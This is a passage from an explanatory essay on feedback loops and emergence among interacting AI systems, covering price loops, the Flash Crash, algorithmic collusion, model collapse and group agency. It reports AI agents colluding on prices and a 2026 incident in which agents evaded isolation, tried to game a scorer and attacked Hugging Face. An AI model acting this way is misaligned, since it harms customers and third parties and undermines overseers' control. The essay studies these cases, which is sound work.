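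Language models add a further difficulty because they accept almost any text. If a parser stops supplying the date of a storm, a conventional program that requires the date will usually stop with an error. A language model may instead infer a plausible date from the rest of the claim and continue. This tolerance makes language models easy to connect to other systems, but a mismatch can also pass through several components before anyone notices it.

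## What happens when AI systems react to each other's outputs

In a loop, an error can return to the component that made it, and may be larger when it does. A harmless example occurred in 2011 between two booksellers on Amazon. A researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at Berkeley wanted a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen describes checking the page repeatedly until he worked out the sellers' pricing rules.

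Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Loop gain is the factor by which one trip round a loop multiplies a change. Here it was

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

so prices rose by about 27 per cent a day. At that rate, a $100 book passes $23 million after 52 rounds. Eisen saw only the end of the climb, but his figures allow a check on the multipliers. The dearer copy cost $3,536,675.57 on his second day of watching and $23,698,655.93 at the peak. Eight rounds at these multipliers take the first price to within $50 of the second.

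Neither rule makes prices keep rising by itself. If the rival's price stays at $100, profnath charges $99.83 or bordeebook charges $127.06, and the price stays there. Both rules had a plausible purpose. Eisen supposed that profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else, while bordeebook did not own the book and needed a markup to cover buying a copy if someone ordered one. Any markup above about 0.17 per cent would have made prices keep rising when combined with profnath's rule. The price peaked on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed, and bordeebook's followed it down to $134.97.

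Other loops settle at a stable value. Suppose that in each round a quantity *x* becomes *gx* + *c*, where *g* is the loop gain and *c* is a constant amount added from outside. If *g* is between 0 and 1, *x* settles at *c*/(1 − *g*), so adding $10 a round brings *x* to $20 when the gain is 0.5 and to $100 when it is 0.9. If *g* is above 1, *x* keeps growing until something stops it. The booksellers' gain was constant because their rules never changed, but in a financial market the gain depends on how everyone else is trading at the time.

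### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices already down over 4 per cent fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010), by staff of the US futures and share regulators, the CFTC and SEC. It starts with a mutual fund that wanted to protect its shareholdings against a fall. At 2:32 p.m. the fund began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion in total.

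The fund used a program set to target 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale went. Within the previous year, the same fund had made another very large sale, partly by hand and partly with programs that factored in price and time. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell in that earlier sale, compared with 20 minutes in this one.

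High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold much, were probably among the first buyers. According to the staff report, they built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts and then, between 2:41 and 2:44, sold about 2,000 of them. In those minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts. The fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. Much of that volume was the same contracts changing hands, so it was a weaker sign than usual that there were plenty of buyers. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with.

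A rough calculation shows how the fund's rule could feed itself. Suppose every contract it sold led to *m* contracts of trading in the following minute. The rule would then sell another 0.09*m* contracts, so the loop gain would be 0.09*m*, which exceeds 1 once *m* is above 11. In a calm market, a contract might pass through two or three hands before it reached someone who wanted to keep it, and the loop would die out. When programs pass contracts back and forth, the same rule can accelerate. (The fund's order would still have ended at 75,000 contracts, and plenty of other people were selling.)

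Meanwhile, standing orders to buy E-mini contracts fell from about 100,000 in the morning to 15,000 by 2:40 and about 1,000 a few minutes later. Gregg Berman, an SEC official who worked on the investigation, gave these figures in a speech, *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (2010). Orders close to the current price had held steady for most of the day, so a program that watched only those would have had little warning. At 2:45:28 the futures exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices then began to rise, even though the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

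Individual shares also crashed. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, carried the fall into the stock market by buying cheap futures and selling shares. Many trading firms' systems then paused automatically because prices had moved too far. Each pause protected the firm that had installed it, but together the pauses removed the buyers. For some orders, the only quotes left were placeholders that nobody had expected to use, and shares traded for a cent or for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades. Berman compared the afternoon to a stadium where half the spectators stand and half sit, so many cannot see, although everyone could if they all stood or all sat.

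### The dispute over what caused the crash

The futures exchange, CME, objected that the fund's sale was legitimate and too small to blame. In a response quoted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), it pointed out that 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 per cent of the day's volume. But volume counts a contract every time it changes hands, so it is a poor measure of how much the market had to absorb. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who were selling to reduce their holdings sold about 30,000 more contracts than longer-term buyers bought. The fund's program sold about 35,000 in the same period. Without the fund, there would have been no shortage of buyers, assuming everyone else had traded the same way, which they might not have.

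In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May to examine the role of high-frequency traders. Over 15,000 accounts traded, and the researchers classed the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders. Together, these 16 accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts during the four days, so they could not have absorbed a gap of 30,000. The second-by-second relationship between their holdings and prices was much the same while prices collapsed as on the three days before, but slower intermediaries changed their behaviour.

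As far as this evidence goes, the fastest programs traded on 6 May as they did every day, without malfunctioning, but in a market where that behaviour had become harmful. In a 2014 version of the paper, the researchers wrote that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". Berman similarly found that they neither started the wave of selling nor steadied prices, but "did ride that wave down".

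In 2015 the US government named another suspect in the crash, the London trader Navinder Sarao. CFTC (2015) alleged that he ran a program that placed large sell orders at least three or four price levels away from the best offer, moved them whenever the market moved, and cancelled over 99 per cent of them. Such "spoofing" is meant to make other traders expect prices to fall. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. The Los Angeles Times wrote only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

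In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) thought it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. They reconstructed the E-mini's order book millisecond by millisecond and found that imbalances among orders far from the current price had almost no relationship with later prices. Their data were consistent with the official account, which attributes the crash to a large sale in a nervous market. They could not rule out that some program had reacted to those distant orders, because nobody outside the trading firms knows what the programs did.

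They also found a possible cause that the official account does not emphasise. Reported prices for a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 arrived later and later as the crash developed. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label the reports as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they distrusted the data, or the rapid trading may have slowed the reports. In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen offer suggestive evidence that arbitrage between markets broke down, leaving a large seller with only the buyers in one market. INSEAD Knowledge reports that the first shares to lose this link between markets were also the first to crash.

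These accounts differ on the trigger and on which connection failed, but in each of them participants react to one another, and none depends on a sophisticated program. The fund's rule was about as simple as the booksellers'. The high-frequency traders' code is secret, but code that had learned nothing could have produced the observed pattern. The crash is therefore good evidence that a loop can do damage even when none of its parts is intelligent. It is weaker evidence about current AI systems, which might notice that a price makes no sense. A program that took price into account would have sold more slowly on 6 May, and a language model asked to list a textbook for $2 million might well question the instruction.

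### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Loops of more capable systems may fail less visibly, by settling on an outcome that benefits the systems' owners and harms everyone else. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied this with two simulated firms that sell similar products. Each unit costs 1 to make. If each firm sets its most profitable price given the other's current price, both charge about 1.47. A single owner of both firms would charge about 1.92.

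A learning program sets each firm's price. It chooses from 15 possible prices and remembers both firms' prices from the previous period, which gives 225 possible situations. For every situation *s* and price *p*, it keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *p*) of the profit it can expect in the long run. After charging *p*, earning profit π and arriving in a new situation *s′*, it updates the estimate:

*Q*(*s*, *p*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *p*) + α [π + δ max<sub>*p′*</sub> *Q*(*s′*, *p′*)]

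Here α controls how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ, set to 0.95 in the main experiments, is the weight on the next period's profit relative to this one's. The program first chooses prices mostly at random, then gradually shifts to whichever price has the highest estimate. It is not told to cooperate and cannot send messages. But the two programs form a loop, because each firm's price is part of the other's next situation.

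In the main experiment, the two programs captured about 85 per cent of the extra profit a single owner could have made. To find out why neither undercut the other, the researchers forced one program to lower its price for a single period. The other program cut its own price in response, and both prices rose back to roughly their earlier levels over the next few periods. The brief price war made the initial cut unprofitable in nearly every case. The share of extra profit captured fell to 64 per cent with three firms and 56 per cent with four.

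The programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to learn this. A shop that changes its prices once a day would take almost 1,400 years to go through 500,000 periods, while a seller that changes them every minute would need about one year. The result also depends on the learning method. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) let similar programs also calculate what they would have earned at the prices they did not choose, and prices ended up close to the competitive level.

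German petrol stations, which must report every price change to a public authority, provide evidence from real markets. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) had no list of stations that used pricing software, so in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* they looked for stations whose behaviour changed abruptly after such software became widely available in 2017. The signs included more price changes a day, smaller changes and faster responses to rivals.

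In places with only two competing stations, margins rose by 28 per cent on average when both appeared to adopt the software, but did not rise when only one did. Stations with no nearby competitor showed no increase. If the software had only helped stations predict demand, stations without competitors and stations that adopted alone should have benefited too. The rise also took about a year to appear, which would fit programs that had to learn to respond to each other.

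The study cannot show that they learned this, since the researchers did not have the software and may have misclassified some stations. A much simpler mechanism could also raise margins. If a station's program matches every price cut within minutes, its competitor gains almost nothing by cutting. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) showed that simple rules which react quickly to a rival's price can push prices above the competitive level, even if the programs have not learned to punish price cuts. The petrol study is therefore stronger evidence for the effect of two programs reacting to each other than for any ability to collude.

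### Language models as price-setters

Language models do not need hundreds of thousands of rounds to arrive at high prices, because they have already been trained on a great deal of text about business. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 set prices in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. Before each decision, the model received recent prices and profits along with notes it had written earlier. Two copies soon charged more than the competitive price, although their instructions did not mention cooperation.

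Small differences in the wording of the instructions changed the prices the models set. One version included a reminder that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales. Prices were lower with this version, though still above the competitive level. The models' notes showed more concern about starting a price war with the other version. An ordinary business owner could write either version without thinking of forming a cartel.

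Later experiments let the models communicate. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) found that sellers in a simulated auction market colluded more when they could message one another. Collusion also varied with the model and with pressure from a simulated superior. In February 2026, Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by having them run simulated businesses, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to competing vending-machine agents, which then raised their prices. Claude had been instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance.

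All of these language models are general models used in a narrow role. When one writes to a competitor to suggest a price, it does so at least partly because it was trained on text about cartels. The learning programs in Calvano and colleagues' market had no information about cartels, so their high prices had to come from the interaction. This makes them better evidence that combining systems can produce behavior that none of them has alone. For predicting what a company might see if it deployed agents today, the language models are more informative. Neither kind of experiment includes customers who complain or new firms that enter the market when margins are high, either of which could bring prices down.

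### Models trained on model output

Models are already commonly trained on text or images from earlier models, which creates a much slower feedback loop. Each cycle takes a whole generation of models, and the output may become less varied.

The simplest case involves only a normal distribution, or bell curve. Suppose an insurer has 100 real claims for spoiled food, with an average of $250 and a standard deviation of $80. The insurer fits a normal distribution to these claims and draws 100 artificial claims from it. It then fits a new distribution to the artificial claims, draws another 100 from that, and so on, without using the real claims again.

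The usual way to fit the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is to average the squared distances of the *n* claims from their own mean. Because the mean comes from the same claims, it lies closer to them than the true mean does, and the variance comes out slightly too small on average:

E[σ²<sub>*t*+1</sub>] = (1 − 1/*n*) σ²<sub>*t*</sub>

The loop gain for the variance is therefore 0.99 when *n* is 100. After 100 generations, the expected variance is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 37 per cent, of the original, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about $48. If the average stayed at $250, claims above $450 would go from one in 160 to about one in 55,000. A fraud model trained on the artificial claims would have almost no examples of large honest ones. The average also drifts, since each generation adds a random error to it.

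Statisticians can remove the bias by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*. This does not solve the insurer's problem, because the variance still moves up and down at random, and a rise of 10 per cent followed by a fall of 10 per cent leaves 99 per cent of the original. After 100 generations, a typical run has lost nearly two-thirds of its variance, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average across runs at its original level.

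With a million claims per generation instead of 100, the same loss would take about a million generations, so sampling error alone cannot explain a rapid decline in a model trained on an enormous amount of text. Real models add other errors because they cannot represent the data perfectly and training does not find the best possible version of them. These errors can also accumulate.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues reported such a decline in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a new set of text, trained the next model on that text and repeated the process. The models increasingly produced sequences to which the original model would have assigned a high probability, but they also began to make errors that it would never have made. By the ninth generation,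 a prompt about medieval church architecture led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The decline was much smaller when the researchers kept a random 10 per cent of the original data in every generation.

A little real data helps a lot, as the insurer's example shows. If ten of the 100 claims in each generation are new real ones, the expected variance settles at about 95 per cent of the original instead of falling towards zero. The real claims add fresh variety in every round, which makes them the constant push *c* in the loop equation.

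Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that the collapse experiments also assumed, unrealistically, that each generation's data replaces everything before it. In practice, the old data still exists. For a simple linear model, they showed that replacing the data makes the extra error grow in proportion to the number of generations. If each generation's output is added to the existing data instead, the extra error never exceeds about 1.64 (π²/6) times that of the first generation. The newest output makes up a smaller and smaller share of the total, so its errors matter less. Experiments with language models, image models and models of molecules gave the same pattern.

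Keeping the real data prevents a runaway decline, but it may not prevent all harm. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) analysed models trained on a mixture of real and synthetic data. It found that even a small fixed share of poor synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows, where a model trained on clean data would continue to improve. In this analysis, the model doesn't get worse with each generation. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) counted eight definitions of "model collapse" in the research, some of which conflict. It concluded that the most alarming predictions depend on conditions that do not match how developers train models.

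On the evidence so far, their conclusion looks right for the large developers. These companies keep their older data and filter what their models write before training on it, for example by discarding mathematical answers that fail a check. Filtering can make a model better than the one that produced its data, which cannot happen with the fitted bell curve. It can also narrow the data if the filter favours one style, or if the filtering model makes the same mistakes as the model that produced the data. A company that fine-tunes a small model every month on its own system's past decisions is closer to the 2024 experiment, particularly if it no longer collects human decisions.

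## Whether a network can have properties or goals of its own

The $23 million textbook price came from two pricing rules acting together. People often call such results emergent, but the word has several meanings, and some imply much more than others about what a network of AI systems might do.

A property of a whole is weakly emergent if it follows from the parts and their interactions but is unexpected given the rules that govern the parts. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, takes this idea from the philosopher David Chalmers and contrasts it with strong emergence, where nobody could deduce the facts about the whole from facts about the parts, even in principle. The textbook price is weakly emergent, because anyone who knows both sellers' rules can calculate it, although neither seller seems to have expected it. Strong emergence is hard to reconcile with a network of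 ordinary programs, because someone who had all the code, inputs and random numbers could run the network again and get the same result.

Surprise alone is poor evidence of emergence, because it depends on what the observer knows. If one seller had typed three extra zeros, the price would have surprised buyers just as much, but a single part of the network would have caused it.

AI researchers also use "emergent abilities" to mean abilities that appear in larger versions of a model but not in smaller ones. This sense compares one model with another, not a whole with its parts. Some of these abilities may seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers score a test, even though the models improve steadily with size. Suppose a model's accuracy on each digit of a sum rises from 50 to 80 to 95 per cent as the model grows. If the test gives credit only when all ten digits are right, and errors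 are independent, the score rises from 0.1 to 11 to 60 per cent.

Claims about what a network has as a whole also differ in strength. The weakest is that it has a collective pattern, such as the rising price. A stronger claim is that it has a collective capability, something it can do that no component can do alone, as the five gates could add. The patchwork AGI hypothesis is a very ambitious claim of this kind. The strongest is that it has a collective goal, an outcome that the network as a whole pursues. The adder shows that a network can have a capability without a goal, so evidence that a network has a capability is not evidence that it has a goal.

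### Information that only the whole carries

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) proposes a criterion for emergence that does not depend on anyone's expectations. It compares what the parts of a system reveal about an outcome separately with what they reveal together.

The adder gives a simple example. Its sum digit *S* is 1 when exactly one of the inputs *A* and *B* is 1. If both inputs are random, someone who knows only *A* still has an even chance of guessing *S*, and the same is true of *B*. Someone who knows both can work out *S* exactly. Mutual information, written *I*, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

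*I*(*A*; *S*) = 0 bits, *I*(*B*; *S*) = 0 bits, *I*(*A*, *B*; *S*) = 1 bit

Partial information decomposition splits the total into four terms:

*I*(*A*, *B*; *S*) = redundant + unique to *A* + unique to *B* + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either input, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from both together. Here the entire bit is synergistic. Riedl and Rosas would call a system's behaviour emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task.

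Their criterion does not always match the definition of weak emergence. The adder has synergy, although its designer expected every result. The booksellers' prices surprised people, but once the two rules were running, either price alone was enough to predict both of the next day's prices, so the two prices gave redundant information.

Measuring synergy is harder in larger systems. Researchers have proposed several definitions of redundancy, some with conflicting requirements, and the amount of synergy they find can depend on which one they use. The number of terms also grows so quickly that a full calculation is impractical for six or more components, so researchers often measure pairs or triplets instead.

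### Conventions among language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether groups of language models would agree on a convention without central coordination. In the main experiment, 24 copies of one model played a naming game in random pairs. Each player chose one of ten letters. Both players gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 otherwise. Each player's prompt listed its last five rounds and instructed it to maximise its own points, without mentioning a larger group.

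The groups settled on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models. Groups of 200 also reached agreement. A much simpler simulation, in which agents only remember past words and use them to guess the next one, produced a similar curve. The process requires very little intelligence, so narrow systems could form conventions too.

The choice of letter was less predictable. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, a player with no history chose each about half the time, yet groups settled on M more often than Q. To find the cause, Ashery and colleagues examined how one model, Llama 3.1, responded to its first two rounds. If a player had no preference between the letters, replacing its history with the mirror image (the same history with Q and M swapped) would swap its chances of choosing Q and M, so the two percentages in each row below would add up to 100.

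| First two rounds (own letter / partner's letter) | Chooses M next | Chooses M next after the mirror image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two failures: Q/M, then M/Q | 54.9% | 84.8% |
| Failure, then match: Q/M, then M/M | 100.0% | 0.4% |
| Match, then failure: Q/Q, then Q/M | 93.6% | 15.9% |
| Two matches: M/M, then M/M | 99.9% | 1.1% |

The eight histories are about equally likely, and on average the player chooses M 56.3 per cent of the time. Nearly four-fifths of this preference comes from players that failed to match twice. The group then amplifies the preference, because players almost always repeat a letter that has just worked. A small lead for M therefore produces more matches on M, which lead more players to choose it.

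Ashery and colleagues describe this as a collective bias that can arise among agents with no individual bias. The agents have no individual bias when their memory is empty, but the table shows that a single agent favours M once it has a history. A tester could therefore have found the preference by giving one agent invented histories. The bias is a good example of weak emergence because it follows from how each agent behaves but does not show up when one agent is tested with an empty memory.

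The researchers also took groups that had settled on one of the two letters and added agents that always chose the other, to see how many it would take to overturn the convention. Overturning the more popular letter took more of these agents than overturning the weaker one. The threshold was 2 per cent, or one agent in a group of 48, in one case involving Llama 3, and 67 per cent in another involving Llama 2. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents that started with the weaker letter abandoned it even when no such agents were added. All the groups consisted of copies of one model choosing between arbitrary letters, so these thresholds may not apply to mixed groups or to conventions that matter more.

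### Testing for coordination

Unlike agreeing on a letter, many group tasks require members to do different things. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) studies one such task, a game in which ten agents each propose a whole number and the total must equal a hidden target. The agents cannot see one another's guesses and don't know the size of the group. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

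Suppose the target is 253. If all ten agents always guess the same number, their total is a multiple of ten, so it can be 250 or 260 but never 253. The group succeeds if three agents guess 26 and seven guess 25, but the agents have no way to discuss who should guess which number.

Riedl ran 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with three kinds of prompt. A third of the groups received only the rules. In another third, each agent also received a persona, with an occupation, personality and values. The rest received personas and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. One of his measures was

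*S* = *I*(*V<sub>t</sub>*; *V<sub>t+1</sub>*) − Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *I*(*X<sub>k,t</sub>*; *V<sub>t+1</sub>*)

Here *V<sub>t</sub>* is the group's total error in round *t*, and *X<sub>k,t</sub>* is how far agent *k*'s guess was from an equal share of the target. A positive score means the group's error predicts its next error better than the summed separate contributions of the individual guesses do. A negative score does not rule out synergy, because the formula subtracts redundant information once for every agent that carries it.

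After correction for statistical bias, the typical score was above zero with all three prompts. When Riedl compared each group with shuffled versions of its own data, about 3.5 per cent of groups passed the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, no more than would be expected by chance, but the combined result across all groups was highly significant. His data are therefore better evidence of a general tendency towards synergy than of synergy in any particular group.

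The prompts changed how the agents coordinated. The guesses of three agents together predicted the group's next error only when the prompt told agents to think about the others. Agents also took on more distinct and stable roles with this prompt. But the three agents' guesses predicted the error no better than those of the best pair among them, so Riedl found alignment between pairs and no sign of more complex cooperation.

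The success rate did not differ significantly between the prompts. In a statistical model, synergy and redundancy predicted success only in combination, which fits the idea that a group needs both a shared aim and different roles. Riedl also tested more directly whether the third prompt improved performance by increasing synergy, but the result fell just short of significance. Three other capable models gave broadly similar results, while the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept overshooting and undershooting.

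Riedl was not trying to show that a group could beat a single agent. One agent choosing the whole total could simply halve the range after each round. He also warns against treating synergy as a sign of sophisticated thought, because it occurs in very simple systems. Riedl and Rosas describe research that found synergy between attention heads, which are small processing units inside a single language model. Finding synergy therefore does not show that several agents have become one.

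### Schneider's megasystems

Schneider thinks networks of AI systems could develop goals. She uses "megasystem" to mean many AI services, often from competing owners, that interact as one larger system. A megasystem might include search engines, chatbots, sensors, phones and the people who use them.

Schneider's megasystem control problem is that no company or government has the authority or means to control a whole network of AI systems. Each developer can correct its own product, but the products may compete, and some users may try to subvert them. She compares testing one product to studying a single bird to explain a flock.

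Her network identification problem is that even specialists may be unable to tell where a network begins and ends. Several networks can use the same app for different purposes, and some participants may be hidden. In the loop of repair quotations described earlier, for example, the insurer might think its network ends with its own parser, although its published settlements help set the prices on the next quotations the parser reads.

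Both problems can exist without a collective goal. The Flash Crash involved many owners and no common purpose, and researchers still disagree about which participants and connections mattered most. The identification problem also makes it harder to establish that a megasystem has a goal, because an observer must first decide which systems belong to it.

Schneider's evidence for collective goals is weaker. Her main example is an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of agents played simulated hide-and-seek. Agents stockpiled objects to gain an advantage over the other team, which she treats as a sign of power-seeking. But hide-and-seek already gives each side a goal, and collecting objects is a means to it, so the example does not show that a team acquired a goal its members lacked. It does suggest that competition can lead agents to unexpected strategies, even when they are narrow systems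 that can only play one game.

Schneider also mentions the erratic conversations of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, and argues that if one chatbot can behave unexpectedly, many interacting ones could too. This is a reasonable argument for expecting surprises, but a surprise need not involve a goal, as the example of the booksellers showed. She is cautious about whether a worldwide system of this kind already exists. She writes that its capacities could be hidden, and expects one within five to ten years if current trends continue.

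### What would count as a goal of the whole

Drexler argued that goal-directed parts need not form a goal-directed whole, because a system of rational agents need not maximise any utility function. Economists call an agent rational if its choices are consistent enough to describe as maximising a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome.

Voting gives an example. Suppose three models rank the insurer's options for a claim:

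- Model 1 prefers paying to investigating, and investigating to rejecting.
- Model 2 prefers investigating to rejecting, and rejecting to paying.
- Model 3 prefers rejecting to paying, and paying to investigating.

Two of the three models prefer paying to investigating, two prefer investigating to rejecting, and two prefer rejecting to paying. A utility function for the group would have to score paying above investigating, investigating above rejecting, and rejecting above paying. This is impossible, even though each model's own preferences are consistent.

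This shows that a network can lack a goal, but not that it must. An orchestrator with one objective could overrule the votes and make the network's choices consistent. Drexler acknowledged that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour need study.

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit examine when a group counts as an agent. On their account, an agent has some representation of how things are, some motivation for how they should be, and the capacity to act to bring them closer to that state. A company can meet these conditions through its accounts, its plans and the staff who act on them. The account does not require consciousness, so it can also apply to software.

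A group agent also needs reasonably consistent judgements, which majority voting does not guarantee. Suppose three models must decide whether an insurance policy covers storms and whether a storm hit the owner's address. The insurer should pay only if both answers are yes.

| | Policy covers storms? | Storm hit the address? | Pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model 2 | Yes | No | No |
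| Model 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority votes for both reasons to pay but against the payment that follows from them. The insurer could fix this by having the models vote only on the first two questions and deriving the decision from the answers. The network would then pay a claim that two of its three models would vote against paying. List and Pettit use cases like this to argue that a group's judgements can depend entirely on its members without matching what most of them think. This does not require strong emergence, since anyone who knows the votes and the rule can work out the network's judgement.

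A system with a goal should be able to try another route when its path is blocked, not just tend to end up in the same state. A marble pushed away from the bottom of a bowl rolls back, but it does not go round a wall in its path. The groups in the naming game are more like the marble. They drift towards M because each agent repeats what worked, and no part of the group keeps track of whether the others agree.

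The narrow pricing programs that Calvano and colleagues studied come closer to having a shared goal, because after a forced price cut both returned to high prices, which benefited them both. But each program was already learning to maximise its own firm's profit, which explains the behaviour without assuming the pair had a goal of its own.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case of a large group of AI agents acting together occurred in July 2026, during OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by researchers at METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took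 part in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

Many of these agents had exercises that an accidental flaw in the tests made impossible to solve as intended, and they began looking for ways to make the automated scorer accept a false solution. METR's report concludes that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. In a shorter summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) lists other reasons, including finding solutions to particular exercises and obtaining shared resources. The investigators based these conclusions partly on the reasoning that the agents wrote as they worked, which is unusually direct evidence but may not fully reveal what caused an agent's actions.

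The agents formed collective patterns. They developed shared terms for halting or vetoing work, and one agent became a major coordinator. When Wijk and colleagues traced the assignments of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work that led back to that coordinator. The agents did not always cooperate well, and some of their efforts ended in conflict.

The investigators also believe the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Part of the advantage came from having many separate runs. An agent cannot observe what happens after its own run ends, but agents still running can learn about it. This is good evidence of a collective capability, although nobody tested a single agent with the same total computing power.

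Some observers also saw a collective purpose. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Andrew Hall of Anthropic pointed to "rational sacrifice" among the agents. David Rein, a METR employee who did not work on the report, described them as a "complex mini-society". Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own exercises, to gain information for the others.

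An agent that was only trying to pass its own exercise would have had little reason to make this sacrifice. But the sacrifice was often smaller than it sounds. Recruiters often looked for volunteers with little of their computing budget left, and at least one argued that the volunteer had no score left to lose, because the agents wrongly believed that the scorer would disqualify those that had seen a certain answer. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents were generally inclined to help their "peers". A shared aim and this inclination can explain most of the cooperation without a goal that exists only at the level of the group.

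The similarity of the agents probably mattered too. One unreleased OpenAI model was responsible for most of the attack, and Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, also involved, accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90 per cent joined it, even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. A reason that leads one copy of a model to join is likely to lead other copies to join too. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of a group mind than the same agreement among 533 unrelated people would be.

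By List and Pettit's standard, the group was at least close to being an agent for a few days. It had a shared record of what its members knew, it pursued an outcome, and when one approach failed, its members tried others. An early organiser passed its work to a successor with a larger budget. But many members already had the group's goal. Activity related to the attack fell sharply after many runs ended, including those of every central coordinator the investigators had identified. The agents had also found nothing useful about the scorer, so it is unclear whether the group could have continued under new coordinators.

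The incident is better evidence for Schneider's identification problem than for her control problem. OpenAI owned all the agents, so the case does not show what happens when competing companies each control part of a network. But a network did form among agents that their developer intended to keep apart, and its boundaries were hard to establish even afterwards. The investigators at first mistook an agent's name for a phase of one of the group's projects, and their data left out a small part of the communication. They also relied on AI agents to read the records, including agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, and were not confident that they would have noticed if that model had lied.

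All the agents in the incident were general systems in a narrow role. They could read a message from an unfamiliar agent, work out what it was for, and decide to abandon their assigned exercise. The fraud model in the freezer claim cannot do any of this. The case is therefore strong evidence that giving a general agent a narrow task does not keep its behaviour narrow, but very weak evidence that networks of narrow systems will develop goals.

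A network of narrow systems could acquire a goal through the way its components are selected. Schneider notes that AI networks evolve under pressures such as market forces, computing costs and regulation. Suppose the insurer regularly replaces its parser, fraud model and letter generator with whichever versions lead to the fewest complaints. After several rounds, the letters might be harder to understand, and the fraud model might flag the kinds of customers who tend to complain. If a regulator required clearer letters, the same selection might favour a slower complaints form instead. None of the components would have the goal of reducing complaints, and nobody at the company need have intended to reduce them by these means.

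## Whether people lose influence when AI systems serve each other

People could lose influence over an economy run by AI systems even if no network of them has a goal of its own. Several researchers argue that ordinary competition between firms could bring this about. The argument has four premises:

1. Firms replace people with AI at more and more steps, because AI is cheaper or faster.
2. Firms run by AI increasingly buy from and sell to one another.
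3. People's needs therefore shape fewer of the economy's decisions.
4. No firm or country can stop on its own without losing out to those that carry on.

### The production web

Andrew Critch's 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* presents the argument as a set of short stories. In the first, technology companies sell software that advises managers. The software turns out to be able to manage staff directly, and firms that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to trade with one another and with robotic factories that can build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it.

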